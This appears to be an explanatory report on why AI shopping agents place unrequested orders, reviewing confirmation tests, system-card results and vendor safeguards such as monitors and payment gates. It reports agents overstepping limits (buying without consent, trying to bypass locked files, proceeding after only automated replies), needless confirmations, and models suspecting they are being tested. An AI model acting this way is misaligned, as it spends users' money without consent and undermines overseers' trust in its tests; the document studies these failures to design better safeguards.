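
An agent's actions can depend heavily on what it can see. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, gave agents 16 kinds of request, such as cancelling the flight reservation of a customer called Sophia Silva. The records contained two matching reservations, and the researchers varied how much of this the agent's search revealed.

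In tests of three of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the models acted on a reservation in 93% to 100% of runs when the search returned only that one and gave no sign of another. When the search returned one reservation but gave a match count of two, the models opened the second record and never acted.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit. If an agent can't tell two situations apart, whatever it looks up, it will act without asking equally often in both. For shopping, this means even a better model can't avoid clicking an order button that looks exactly like a harmless one, unless it asks about both.

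If an agent buys because it misread a page, its reasoning before the click should be about viewing the terms or moving to the next screen, and these failures should cluster on particular websites. Telling the agent not to buy would do little good, because it wouldn't know that it was buying.

### Limits that get lost or stretched

Fowler gave Operator an address, logins and permission to fill a basket, which together are almost everything an order requires. An agent can treat several small permissions like these as permission to buy, or it can lose track of the original request while handling baskets and delivery times.

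*MobileGrail* gives an example of a broad instruction that an agent could stretch too far. A user tells an agent to do what Ella says, and Ella asks for a transfer to her own account. Under the study's rule, the instruction doesn't cover the transfer, and the user has to authorise it specifically.

Zhang and colleagues built several situations of this kind into their tasks. In some, the user's request has no clear stopping point. In others, an old instruction still seems to apply, or a large amount of material buries an early detail that set the limit. But the runs lasted about five minutes and no more than 35 turns, so they can't show what happens over an afternoon of shopping.

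Agents do much better when they can see an explicit limit. In the experiment by Shimizu and colleagues, the user stated a maximum price. When the researchers set the price 20% above it, the models bought in only 0.4% of cases. Even models that had bought every time when the price was below the limit stopped buying.

Lim and Neo found something similar with files that the system had locked against changes. Without a written rule against editing such files, the three models tried to get around the lock in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. After the researchers added the rule, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never tried, and Kimi K3 tried in 13 sessions. In one of those 13, Kimi K3 first tried to unlock the file, then returned to the rule and left the file alone.

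A missing or forgotten limit seems more dangerous than a stated one, at least in short sessions. If agents make unrequested purchases because they forget limits, an instruction such as "only compare prices" should work well at first and fail more often as the session goes on. Repeating it just before checkout should then help.

### Do agents ask when a request leaves something out?

An agent that is unsure what the user wants can ask. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tested this with a modified version of WebShop. In half of the tasks, Matsnev removed details such as the colour or material, leaving only the product type and price limit. If the agent asked for clarification, it received the full request. The prompt told the agent to find and buy a product, so it had permission to buy but often didn't know exactly what the user wanted.

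The instructions required the agent to rate how incomplete the request was, from 0 to 1, and to ask a question when the rating was 0.5 or higher. GPT-5.1 asked about only 10% of the incomplete requests, while GLM-4.7 asked about 83%. About three-quarters of the questions GPT-5.1 did ask were about requests that were already complete.

The same model did much better in a simulated household, where an incomplete instruction might be to put a mug "somewhere". It asked for clarification on 48% of those instructions and rarely asked when nothing was missing. This may be because a shop returns products even when the request is incomplete. A search for "shirt under $30" returns plenty of shirts, and nothing on the page suggests that the shopper had a colour in mind. Both models are now a generation or more behind the best ones, so the contrast between the two settings matters more than the exact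 rates.

Shoppers often don't know what they have left out of a request. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, people asked for toothpaste without naming a brand and noticed they had a preference only when the agent chose a different one. An agent that guesses and goes straight to the order step gives them no chance to notice this before the purchase.

Zhao and colleagues say an agent may act on a request that rests on an unstated assumption only if the agent has seen that the assumption is true, the user has confirmed it, or the agent discloses it while the action can still be undone. In the egg purchase, the assumption was that Fowler wanted to buy. Nothing he wrote established this, and Operator didn't ask. It reported the order afterwards, but Fowler doesn't say whether he could still have cancelled.

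The 36 older models in the study did much worse than the newest three. The older models acted in 54% of runs when the search showed one record but gave a count of two, and in 20% when it listed both records. Adding a prompt line that restricted the agent to what the user's words authorised cut the 54% to 9%, but it also made many agents hold back when there was only one record and they should have acted.

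When the researchers also made the action reversible for 13 of the older models, those that had been cautious acted more often. Of the 12 that acted despite the count of two, 11 told the user about the doubt in at most half of those runs. A generous returns policy might similarly make a shopping agent more willing to buy without making it more likely to tell the user when it is guessing.

In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs and in 21.6% of the rest. Asking may not have caused the difference, because agents may ask more in tasks where they would have behaved well anyway. The simulated user also always had a clear goal and always refused unauthorised steps, which real people may not do when they are interrupted repeatedly.

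In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both overstepped and asked a question, it asked only after overstepping. Overall, agents overstepped about as often at low reasoning effort (19.3% of runs) as at high effort (19.1%).

### Misreading or missing safeguard?

All five explanations face a good objection. Under OpenAI's launch rule, Operator should have asked before ordering, even if it took "find" to mean "buy". A misunderstanding of Fowler's request may explain why Operator ordered the eggs, but not why it didn't ask first.

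On this view, agents will always misunderstand some requests, and the real failure is that nothing outside the model blocked the purchase. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 "but do not buy it". The agent buys it anyway, using access to the shop account that the user granted weeks earlier. The shop sees valid access and completes the sale, because the instruction not to buy exists only in the records of the company that runs the agent.

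Experiments also show that a model can recognize a problem with the evidence for a product and buy it anyway. Shimizu and colleagues included products whose descriptions gave no information, or conflicting information, about something the shopper cared about. In 60% of the cases where a model committed to such a product, it had flagged the evidence as missing or conflicting. Software that acted on those flags could have prevented the purchases.

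The best evidence for the safeguard view comes from coding agents. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran about 7,500 tests in which an ordinary request, such as tidying a folder, gave the agent a chance to do more than the user wanted. Depending on the model, agents overreached 0.2% to 4.5% of the time in software that pauses to ask before continuing, and 5.4% to 27.7% of the time in more permissive software. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the software.

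The model was the same in each case, so its ability to understand English can't account for the difference. But the programs also differ in their prompts and tools, so the pause may not explain all of it. In the same study, overreach in Anthropic's Claude Code also rose from 0.0% to 17.1% when the researchers removed a passage stating what the agent was allowed to touch. Clear wording and outside checks both seem to matter a great deal.

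The two views are easier to reconcile if we treat an unrequested purchase as two failures in a row. The agent tries to place an order that the user didn't ask for, and then nothing stops it. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent tries to order in 20% of requests to find something and skips the confirmation in 5% of those attempts. One request in 100 then ends in an unrequested purchase, and halving either rate would halve that number.

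An agent that mistakes the order button for a link to the terms makes an unrequested purchase and skips the confirmation in the same click, because it hasn't recognised the order step. A safeguard that relies on the model to recognise that step fails in this situation, but one built into the shop or the payment system would still work. *Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing* (2026) argues for replacing clicks with named actions whose effects are documented, partly because these give software a clear place to run a check.

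A fairly simple experiment could separate the explanations. Researchers would give an agent the same shop and the same confirmation rule in every run, but tell it to "find" a product in half the runs and to "buy" it in the other half. If the agent skipped confirmation equally often under both instructions, the safeguard would be unreliable regardless of the user's wording. If it often tried to order after "find" but always asked first, it would be misreading the request, but the safeguard would be working. If relabelling the button stopped the unconfirmed orders, that would suggest the page's labelling had caused them.

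In the egg purchase, Operator most likely went to the checkout to see the price, and then either didn't recognise the order button or didn't apply the rule about asking for confirmation. Ambiguous language may have contributed, but it is the weakest explanation for why Operator didn't ask.

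## How often do agents skip the confirmation in tests?

In OpenAI's tests, agents failed to ask for confirmation in roughly 6% to 9% of the cases that required it, and in 0% to 2% of those that involved a financial transaction. In a harder test of confusing tasks, OpenAI's models made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% to 7.4% of cases, even when instructed to get approval first. These rates are low for a single purchase, but the chance of at least one failure grows with repeated use, such as when someone uses an agent every week.

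### How a confirmation test works

Researchers write tasks that end in a step the user should approve, such as ordering a kettle or sending an email, and have an agent attempt them. A person, a program or another AI model then checks the record to see whether the agent asked before taking that step. Telling the user afterwards doesn't count, so Operator would have failed when it told Fowler about the eggs only after buying them.

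Confirmation recall measures how often an agent asks for confirmation when one is needed. If 200 tasks need a confirmation and the agent asks in 184 of them, its recall is 92%.

An agent could score 100% by asking before every click, but it would then be impractical for shopping. A good test therefore also counts needless questions. If the test included another 200 tasks that needed no approval, such as comparing kettles, and the agent asked for approval in 30 of them, its rate of needless questions would be 15%.

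OpenAI publishes much more about missed confirmations than about needless ones. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model, lists "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" among the deceptive behaviours the company tracks. But OpenAI estimated how often these behaviours occur from general ChatGPT conversations, so the estimates don't show how often a shopping agent asks for confirmation needlessly.

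Recall also doesn't measure the quality of the agent's question, so an agent that asked Fowler to approve the wrong total for his eggs would have passed.

### Operator's results in January 2025

Before releasing Operator, OpenAI tested it on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. OpenAI reported that Operator asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases where it should have. If each task needed one confirmation and OpenAI ran each task once, Operator skipped about 49 confirmations.

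OpenAI's policy covered actions such as financial transactions, sending emails and deleting calendar events. The company gave no separate score for purchases, so Operator may have scored above or below 92% on them. If the tasks were split evenly, each category would have only about 30, and one more failure would lower that category's score by more than three percentage points.

OpenAI also ran the model on 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected from users, such as making purchases and managing email. It removed the safeguards to see how often the model made mistakes on its own. The model made 13 errors, and users could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were an email sent to the wrong recipient, an order for the wrong food item, a medication reminder set for the wrong date, and two cases in which the model removed labels from a large number of emails.

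With only 100 prompts, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 21%. These errors also differ from unapproved purchases, because a user who receives the wrong noodles did ask for a meal.

OpenAI said that confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%, but it did not explain how it measured this. If OpenAI meant that confirmations would catch nine in ten errors, the 13 errors would fall to one or two. For that to happen, users would have to notice nearly every mistake they were shown, and a user who glances at a medication reminder and taps "yes" may well miss the wrong date.

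### Later OpenAI models

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's browser with OpenAI's research tool. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the agent asked for confirmation in 91.0% of the test cases that required it, about the same as Operator. OpenAI called this an underestimate because a large fraction of the recorded failures were false negatives, apparently cases where the agent had asked but the test didn't record it.

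This was also the first of these reports to score financial transactions separately, and ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation every time. OpenAI gave no matching score for Operator, so we can't tell how much the agents had improved at confirming purchases, the step that went wrong with the eggs.

In March 2026 OpenAI introduced what it called an improved version of the test and ran it on older models too. Scores from this version aren't directly comparable with scores from the earlier one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) added results for four more models that July.

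| Model | Test version | Results published | Financial transactions | General confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Original | January 2025 | Not given | 92% |
| Operator, tested again | Original | July 2025 | Not given | 90.8% |
| Operator with the newer o3 model | Original | July 2025 | Not given | 92.1% |
| ChatGPT agent | Original | July 2025 | 100.0% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | New | March 2026 | 100% | 94% |
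| GPT-5.3-Codex | New | March 2026 | 99% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | New | March 2026 | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | New | July 2026 | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | New | July 2026 | 98% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | New | July 2026 | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | New | July 2026 | 100% | 93% |

The models confirm financial transactions with the user much more reliably than other actions. But the general score has barely changed within either version of the test, and two of the three GPT-5.6 models did slightly worse on financial transactions than GPT-5.5.

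That drop may be noise. OpenAI doesn't give the number of financial tasks, and two percentage points could be one failure in 50 tasks or ten in 500. The number matters for the perfect scores too. If an agent asks for confirmation in all 100 test purchases, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. With 1,000 purchases and no failures, the limit would be about 0.3%.

Confirmation scores can also stay the same while related behaviour changes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a separate test in which the company replayed its employees' coding sessions with the new model. GPT-5.5 was more likely than GPT-5.4 Thinking to take action when the user was only asking questions, although the two models had the same general confirmation score. Confirmation recall is measured on tasks that lead to a risky action, so it may be a poor measure of how often an agent attempts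 that action when nobody wanted it.

### A harder test of unauthorised transactions

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that counts bad outcomes instead of the questions an agent asks. The agent works in realistic versions of workplace software, such as email, web browsers and sales tools. OpenAI made the tasks deliberately difficult, with ambiguous instructions, easily confused items and complicated permissions, but each can be completed safely.

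OpenAI ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when the agent must stop for the user's approval. Users get the policy by default.

| Model | Unauthorised transactions without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The policy made a large difference to the older models. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three, had the worst result in the table with or without the policy, but its result was about five times better with it.

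Most people use these models with the policy, and Astra's 4.3% is then barely better than the 4.6% of Terra, an older and cheaper model. Without the policy (first column), Astra looks far safer than the others, which matters to developers who build a shopping agent on one of these models and leave the policy out.

GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.4% and its 98% score for confirming financial transactions come from tests that measure different things. OpenAI designed the test behind the 7.4% to cause mistakes, so the figure is a poor estimate of what happens in an ordinary purchase, such as a kettle, but a useful warning about unusual ones.

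OpenAI later tested its always-on Dots agents, which run on Astra with their own confirmation policy. The overall rate of severe failures was 0.84% on a still harder selection of these tasks. That rate covers all kinds of harm, including leaked data, not just purchases.

OpenAI also tested a second AI model that reviews certain actions by Dots before they go ahead. It edited records of real sessions by its employees so that an action was no longer allowed, for instance by deleting the part of a message in which the user had permitted it. It tested 30 such cases for each of six kinds of problem, including spending money without sufficient approval. OpenAI also ran the reviewer on 5,000 unedited requests to see how often it blocked actions. The reviewer generally did well but was somewhat weaker when it was unclear whether the user had authorised the action, as it is when a user asks an agent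 to "find" something.

### Comparing companies

OpenAI has published one comparison with an Anthropic model, in its business announcement *GPT‑6 Astra*. It said that Astra produced unintended outcomes 74.7% less often than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 89% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's internal safety test for computer use. That is about 43 unintended outcomes from Claude and 11 from Astra for every 100 from Sol.

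This is weak evidence about shopping. OpenAI wrote the test, used it while training Astra and published the result in an advertisement for the model. The unintended outcomes OpenAI gave as examples were exposing confidential information, sharing a dashboard too widely and deleting data, none of which involves a purchase. OpenAI also reported only relative differences, which could describe a fall from 40% to 10% or from 0.4% to 0.1%.

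Even if every company published its confirmation recall, the percentages would be hard to compare. One company might test mostly clearly labelled "Place order" buttons, while another might include one-click purchases and subscriptions that renew automatically. Companies also disagree about which actions need approval, so an agent can follow its own maker's rule perfectly and still break another company's. A fair comparison would need to test every agent on the same tasks and shops, under the same approval rule.

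### Benchmarks with consent rules

Two public benchmarks include rules about consent, though neither measures how often a shopping agent skips the order confirmation.

Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released a test for them called tau-bench in 2024. An AI model plays a customer who wants, say, to change a flight, and the agent plays the airline's representative. Under the airline's rules, the agent must list the details of a change and get an explicit "yes" before making it. But the main score depends on whether the airline's database is correct at the end and whether the agent gave the customer the right information. An agent that changes the right flight without asking can still pass, so a high score doesn't show that an agent asks for permission.

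ST-WebAgentBench, which researchers at IBM also introduced in 2024, comes closer to measuring how often agents skip the confirmation. It gives browser agents tasks in business software, including the pages staff use to manage a shop, and attaches rules to each task. Some rules require the user's consent before certain actions. Besides the usual completion rate, the benchmark reports "completion under policy", which counts a task only if the agent finished it without breaking any rule.

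If an agent finishes 60 of 100 tasks but breaks a rule in 24 of those 60, its completion rate is 60% and its completion under policy is 36%. The gap was about this large in the original experiments, which tested three agents that are now old. Their average completion under policy was less than two-thirds of their ordinary completion rate. Completion under policy also covers rules unrelated to consent, such as staying within the assigned part of a website, so confirmation recall can't be calculated from it.

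### From one purchase to twenty

A high recall for each purchase can still produce a skipped confirmation fairly soon. If an agent asks with probability r each time, and each purchase is independent of the others, the chance that it asks in all n purchases is r multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one skipped confirmation is therefore:

1 − rⁿ

An agent with 95% recall asks for confirmation in 95% of the purchases that require it. Over 20 such purchases, the chance that it asks every time is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so there is about a 64% chance that it skips at least one confirmation.

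| Recall per purchase | 5 purchases | 20 purchases | 100 purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 34% | 81% | Over 99% |
| 95% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 98% | 10% | 33% | 87% |
| 99% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 99.5% | 2% | 10% | 39% |
| 99.9% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

The 98% row matches GPT-5.6 Sol's score for financial transactions. A household that bought something through such an agent twice a week would make about 100 purchases a year, and at least one would probably go through without the user's confirmation. OpenAI's rounding matters because a true recall of 99.5% can appear as 1.00 in its reports, yet it would give a 39% chance of at least one skipped confirmation over 100 purchases.

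An agent can skip the confirmation and still order the item the user asked for, in which case the purchase is unchecked but harmless. If an agent skipped the confirmation in 5% of purchases and, independently, got 5% of orders wrong, 0.25% of purchases would be both wrong and unchecked. The chance of at least one such purchase in 20 would be about 5%. The real figure could be higher, because a confusing page may cause both mistakes at once.

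### What if the failures aren't independent?

The formula is valid only if skipped confirmations are independent of each other, which is probably false. An agent that fails to recognise a shop's order button will tend to fail there every time.

An agent that always asked for confirmation at 19 shops and never asked at a twentieth would have an average recall of 95% across the shops. If each customer made 20 purchases and picked a shop at random each time, 64% of customers would experience at least one skipped confirmation. If each customer instead picked one shop at random and stayed with it, only 5% would experience any, but they would have 20 each. The average is one skipped confirmation per customer in both cases.

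Results from tau-bench show that an agent's failures can be heavily concentrated in certain tasks. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 61% of the benchmark's retail tasks on a single attempt. If the attempts had been independent and all the tasks equally hard, it would have solved a task eight times in a row only about 2% of the time. It actually did so about 25% of the time, because it solved some tasks almost always and others rarely. These were failures to complete tasks, not skipped confirmations, but it would not be surprising if skipped confirmations were concentrated in the same way.

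A shopper may therefore find the average recall less useful than knowing whether the agent works properly at the three or four shops they use. OpenAI has not published scores for individual websites.

### Why real use may differ from the tests

Test tasks may be harder or easier than ordinary shopping. OpenAI's test of unauthorised transactions is deliberately difficult, so it overestimates how often agents fail in everyday use. A test made mostly of clear requests and familiar checkout pages would give failure rates that are too low.

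Models can also behave differently when they suspect a test. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran Astra through simulated situations designed to reveal deception and sabotage. OpenAI reports that, at one high reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 41.1% of samples. Apollo therefore didn't consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way. An agent that asks for confirmation because it suspects a test might not ask a real customer, though nobody has shown that such suspicion affects confirmations.

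An agent can also ask for confirmation but not wait for a proper answer. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where it was tempted to go beyond the task. Astra tried to ask the user for permission in 81% of cases, but in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of those cases, it recognised in its reasoning that the messages were automated. A judge that checked only whether the agent asked would have passed an agent that did this at a checkout.

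Most tests also cover a shorter period than people's use of an always-on agent, which may handle groceries, a hotel and a birthday present in the same week. OpenAI tried to cover this longer use with two tests of Dots. In the first, something changed halfway through a task, such as the user withdrawing permission. Dots responded correctly in 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 in which the permission explicitly changed.

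In the second test, Dots worked through a series of related tasks, and their permissions often changed between tasks without the user explicitly saying so. OpenAI flagged moderate violations in 8.6% of samples with seven tasks and 19.7% of those with twelve. If each task had carried the same independent risk, the rate would have risen only to about 14%. The violations were actions such as carrying information from one task into another, not purchases, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the extra increase could be chance. But the result fits the worry that agents lose track of what they are allowed to do as they work. Results for the longer series improved when OpenAI set an explicit budget for the model's reasoning.

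## How have vendors changed their confirmation rules?

OpenAI has said since January 2025 that its agents should ask before they buy, but it has changed what happens when they don't. If Operator didn't ask, the order still went through. ChatGPT Wallet, released in November 2026, blocks the payment until the user passes a check such as a fingerprint scan. Other companies' products fall between the two, and some let the user approve a purchase long before it happens.

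### Four ways to enforce a rule

A company that wants its agent to ask before buying can instruct the model to ask, train it to ask, have a second model monitor it, or use ordinary software to block the order until the user approves it. Most products combine several of these methods, which differ in what would stop the model if it tried to place an order without asking.

An instruction is text that the model receives along with the user's request, such as the line telling Operator to get a final confirmation before a purchase. A company can rewrite it in an afternoon. But nothing stops the order if the model fails to follow the instruction, treats the user as having already agreed, or fails to identify a button that places an order. Developers who build products on the model can also leave the instruction out.

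To train a model to ask for confirmation before buying, the company rewards it for asking in many practice tasks, until it asks without a reminder. The model can still fail to ask on a page unlike those in training, and rewards for finishing tasks may discourage asking. The company can't confirm that the model learned the rule by inspecting it, so it has to test the model's behaviour, and fixing a failure may require more training.

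A second model can monitor the agent's actions and pause it. If the agent skips the confirmation in 5 of every 100 orders and the second model catches 90% of those, one order in 200 gets past both. This assumes that the two models' errors are unrelated. If both look at the same screenshot and misclassify a "Continue" button as harmless, the second model will miss the same orders that the agent got wrong. The second model also needs the user's request as input, because an order for eggs looks normal unless the request shows that the user only wanted a price.

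A software gate withholds something the purchase needs, such as a card number, until the user does something the model can't do. Without that action, the order can't go through, however badly the model has misunderstood the user. A gate can still fail if the agent finds a second way to pay, the approval screen shows the wrong total, or the user approves without reading. It also interrupts wanted and unwanted purchases alike.

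### Operator's other safeguards

At launch, Operator did more than ask for confirmation. On sensitive sites such as email and financial services, it had a "watch mode" that required the user to supervise it closely. Fowler reported, in an article reprinted by the NZ Herald, that Operator stopped working on sites such as banks if the user wasn't supervising the browser window. OpenAI also had a "monitor model" that looked for suspicious behaviour and could pause the task.

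None of these safeguards stopped Operator from buying the eggs. Fowler had walked away from his computer when Operator placed the order, so watch mode either didn't cover Instacart or didn't work there. The monitor model was one of OpenAI's defences against hostile websites, whereas Instacart was one of the companies working with OpenAI on Operator.

OpenAI had reserved its closest supervision for sites that seemed sensitive. A grocery shop seems less sensitive than a bank, but with a saved card it can charge the same account. OpenAI also advertised that Operator could run several tasks at once, such as ordering an enamel mug on Etsy while booking a campsite, which makes it harder to supervise.

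Operator's request that the user take over to enter payment details came closest to a check enforced by software, because Operator couldn't type a card number it didn't have. When a card was already saved, Operator didn't need the user to enter one.

### The promise of February 2025

After Fowler reported the egg purchase, OpenAI said it had begun adding "stricter confirmation requirements and enhanced detection of ambiguous scenarios", two changes that address different faults.

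OpenAI started working on fixes before it had finished determining why Operator placed the order. Stricter confirmation requirements would help if Operator had identified the step as a purchase but not as one that needed confirmation. Better detection of ambiguity would help earlier in the task, when Operator could have asked whether Fowler wanted the eggs or just the price. Neither change would help much if Operator had misidentified the order button as one that only opened the next screen.

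The statement also left open whether the stricter requirements would mean a new instruction, more training or a software gate. This matters because only a gate would still have worked if the model had made the same mistake again.

The test scores OpenAI published that July don't show whether the repairs worked. Operator's score was nearly unchanged, but OpenAI may have retested the January version, which lacked the repairs. If it tested a repaired version, the repairs hadn't raised the average score.

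### ChatGPT agent and the Model Spec

In July 2025 OpenAI moved Operator's abilities into ChatGPT and said it would close the separate Operator site within weeks. Users started the new ChatGPT agent by selecting "agent mode" from a menu.

OpenAI kept its central rule for ChatGPT agent, which it trained to ask permission before actions with real consequences, including purchases. It also kept watch mode for some tasks, such as sending email, and trained the agent to refuse bank transfers. Confirmation before a purchase still depended mainly on the model recognising that it was about to buy something. More people could now use the agent, because OpenAI offered it on its $20-a-month plan as well as the $200 one.

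That September OpenAI added a broader principle to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. An agent should stay within a "scope of autonomy" unless the user widens it. This scope is an understanding with the user about which smaller goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop to ask. Under the Model Spec, the agent should also be cautious about side effects the user may not endorse, favour steps that are easy to reverse, and communicate about significant effects.

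Fowler's goal was to learn the lowest delivered price. Filling a basket was a side effect he had partly accepted and could easily undo. Placing the order was one he hadn't accepted, so it would fall outside the scope even if OpenAI had no specific rule about purchases.

This principle covers some cases that a rule about buying could miss, such as the flight that Instinct reportedly cancelled. But the Model Spec affects a purchase only through the training and instructions that OpenAI bases on it, so it can't block a click itself. An agent can also follow the principle faithfully and still be wrong about what the user agreed to.

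### Two rules at once

The same month, OpenAI released Instant Checkout, its first software gate for purchases, in which a person had to tap "Buy".

OpenAI reinforced this with payment tokens, which stood in for a card and were valid only for amounts and merchants the user had permitted. Each order could contain only one item, which made it easy to check. The service was open to both free and paying ChatGPT users in the United States, and began with purchases from American sellers on Etsy, a marketplace for handmade and vintage goods.

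Instant Checkout's software confirmation check covered only purchases made through it. A ChatGPT subscriber could still send ChatGPT agent to other shops' websites, where that check did not apply and the agent had to recognise the order step itself.

In October 2025 OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in. Its agent could use shopping sites where the user was already logged in, so the problem of saved cards returned on a larger scale than in Operator's separate browser. OpenAI made the agent pause on certain sensitive sites, such as those of financial institutions, unless the user was watching.

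Atlas also let the user run the agent logged out. This safeguard is crude but strong, since an agent that isn't logged in to Instacart can't charge the card saved there, even if it treats a request to "find" an item as an instruction to buy it. Logged-out mode works for comparing public prices, but it wouldn't have worked for Fowler, whose search needed his grocery accounts. It also doesn't protect a user who forgets to turn it on.

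### The retreat from Instant Checkout

OpenAI "quietly removed" Instant Checkout on 4 March 2026, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* (2026). Later that month, *OpenAI shifts ChatGPT shopping plans to retailer-run apps* (Mishra, 2026) described a new plan for retailers to have their own apps inside ChatGPT.

The reasons were commercial. Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout* (2026) describes the results as lacklustre, and OpenAI complained about the lack of flexibility.

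OpenAI gave up its strongest protection against unapproved purchases for reasons unrelated to how well it protected shoppers. According to OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026), shoppers who find a Shopify merchant's product in ChatGPT now complete the purchase in that merchant's own shop, which opens in a browser inside the app. Walmart's app in ChatGPT lets shoppers link their Walmart account and pay through Walmart.

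A person who presses the final button loses little from this change, because they still see an order page, though each shop designs its own. The change matters more when an agent operates that page, because OpenAI no longer provides its own button that the model can't press, and a linked account may already have a card saved.

### A purchase with ChatGPT Wallet, step by step

OpenAI returned to a software gate with ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026. Suppose someone asks one of OpenAI's Dots to buy a $30 kettle that comes to $41 with delivery and tax. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) and *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) describe the following order of events.

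1. The user adds a card to Wallet. They do this only once.
2. The Dot finds the kettle and prepares the purchase.
3. The user reviews the item, the $41 total and the card that will pay for it.
4. The user approves with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check, which creates a record of what they allowed the Dot to buy.
5. The payment network, such as Visa, issues a payment token with its own card number, security code and expiry date.
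6. The shop charges the token through its usual checkout, and the charge reaches the real card. Neither the Dot nor the shop sees the real card number.

The user keeps the card's rewards and its protection in eligible disputes, for example over a defective kettle.

The token doesn't exist until the user has approved, so if the Dot interprets "find me a kettle" as "buy me a kettle" at the second step, Wallet gives it nothing to pay with. Hiding the card number alone wouldn't prevent the purchase, as Fowler's saved card showed.

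Wallet protects only purchases that go through it. If a Dot uses a shop account with a saved card, the shop doesn't need a token, so confirmation depends on the agent asking the user. Wallet also has no payment to block when an agent cancels a flight or books a table with a $200 no-show fee.

A confirmation step is also only as reliable as the information on the approval screen. If an agent got the total wrong, as Operator did with an egg order, and the wallet used that total, the user could approve the wrong amount by fingerprint.

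Wallet can also fail by stopping an order that the user wants. Pogorelec points out that a shop's fraud system may decline a legitimate purchase because an agent made it. Some companies don't want agents buying from them at all. United Airlines, for example, said in the week of Wallet's launch that it would block agents from booking tickets.

### OpenAI expects to ask less often

OpenAI advertises the security check on every purchase as one of Wallet's main features, but it doesn't plan to keep asking users to confirm each one. In a statement that Steele quotes, the company says it expects users to eventually "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" by setting limits on spending, product categories or time periods. Users would approve those purchases in advance, with biometric checks and clear records of what they had authorised.

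This would suit routine reorders, such as dishwasher tablets, but it would be less help to someone in Fowler's position. If he had allowed his agent to spend up to $50 a week on groceries and then asked it to find the cheapest eggs, the software would still have let the $31.43 order through. The order would have been within the permitted amount, category and period, and a spending limit doesn't check whether the user asked the agent to buy anything.

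Advance approval would therefore let the model make part of the decision again. The records could help settle a dispute afterwards, but they wouldn't stop the order. OpenAI has said it would add enhanced safeguards, and a sensible one would be to keep asking for confirmation whenever the user's latest message contains words like "find" or "compare".

OpenAI's income from shopping may also affect how often it wants to ask users for confirmation. Merchants paid it a small fee for each purchase completed through Instant Checkout. Constantin cites CNBC's reporting that OpenAI isn't taking a cut of Wallet purchases for now. If that changes, it will lose a fee whenever a user abandons a purchase at the approval screen.

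### Browser agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity

In August 2025, Anthropic began testing Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets its Claude models operate websites. Claude was supposed to ask before high-risk actions such as publishing, purchasing or sharing personal data. Users could choose an experimental "autonomous mode" in which Claude asked less often, but Anthropic kept some safeguards for highly sensitive actions.

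Users could also decide which websites Claude was allowed to use. This setting could keep Claude out of a grocery shop altogether, but it couldn't let Claude compare prices there while preventing it from ordering.

In December 2025, Google described a design for its Chrome browser agent that relies more on a second model, called the User Alignment Critic. This model compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can reject the action. It sees information about the action but not the raw contents of the web page, so that text planted on the page can't easily mislead it.

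Of these designs, the critic comes closest to checking for the problem in the egg purchase, whether an order serves a request to find a price. But because the critic is isolated, it may be unable to tell that a click places an order if the agent mistakenly describes the click as only opening the next page. Google therefore added a separate rule that the agent should pause before a purchase or payment and either get permission or have the user complete the step.

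Google's agentic checkout, launched in November 2025, tracks prices for the user but requires approval before it places an order. The user picks a product, chooses details such as size and colour, and sets a price. If the price falls far enough, Google sends a notification. Once the user confirms the purchase and delivery details, Google buys the item on the shop's website with Google Pay.

Perplexity said in October 2025 that its Comet browser asked for explicit confirmation before sensitive actions such as sending an email or placing an order. It described this as part of its defence against prompt injection, but a reliable confirmation step would also have stopped Comet's purchase in Guardio's watch test.

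### Amazon's advance approval

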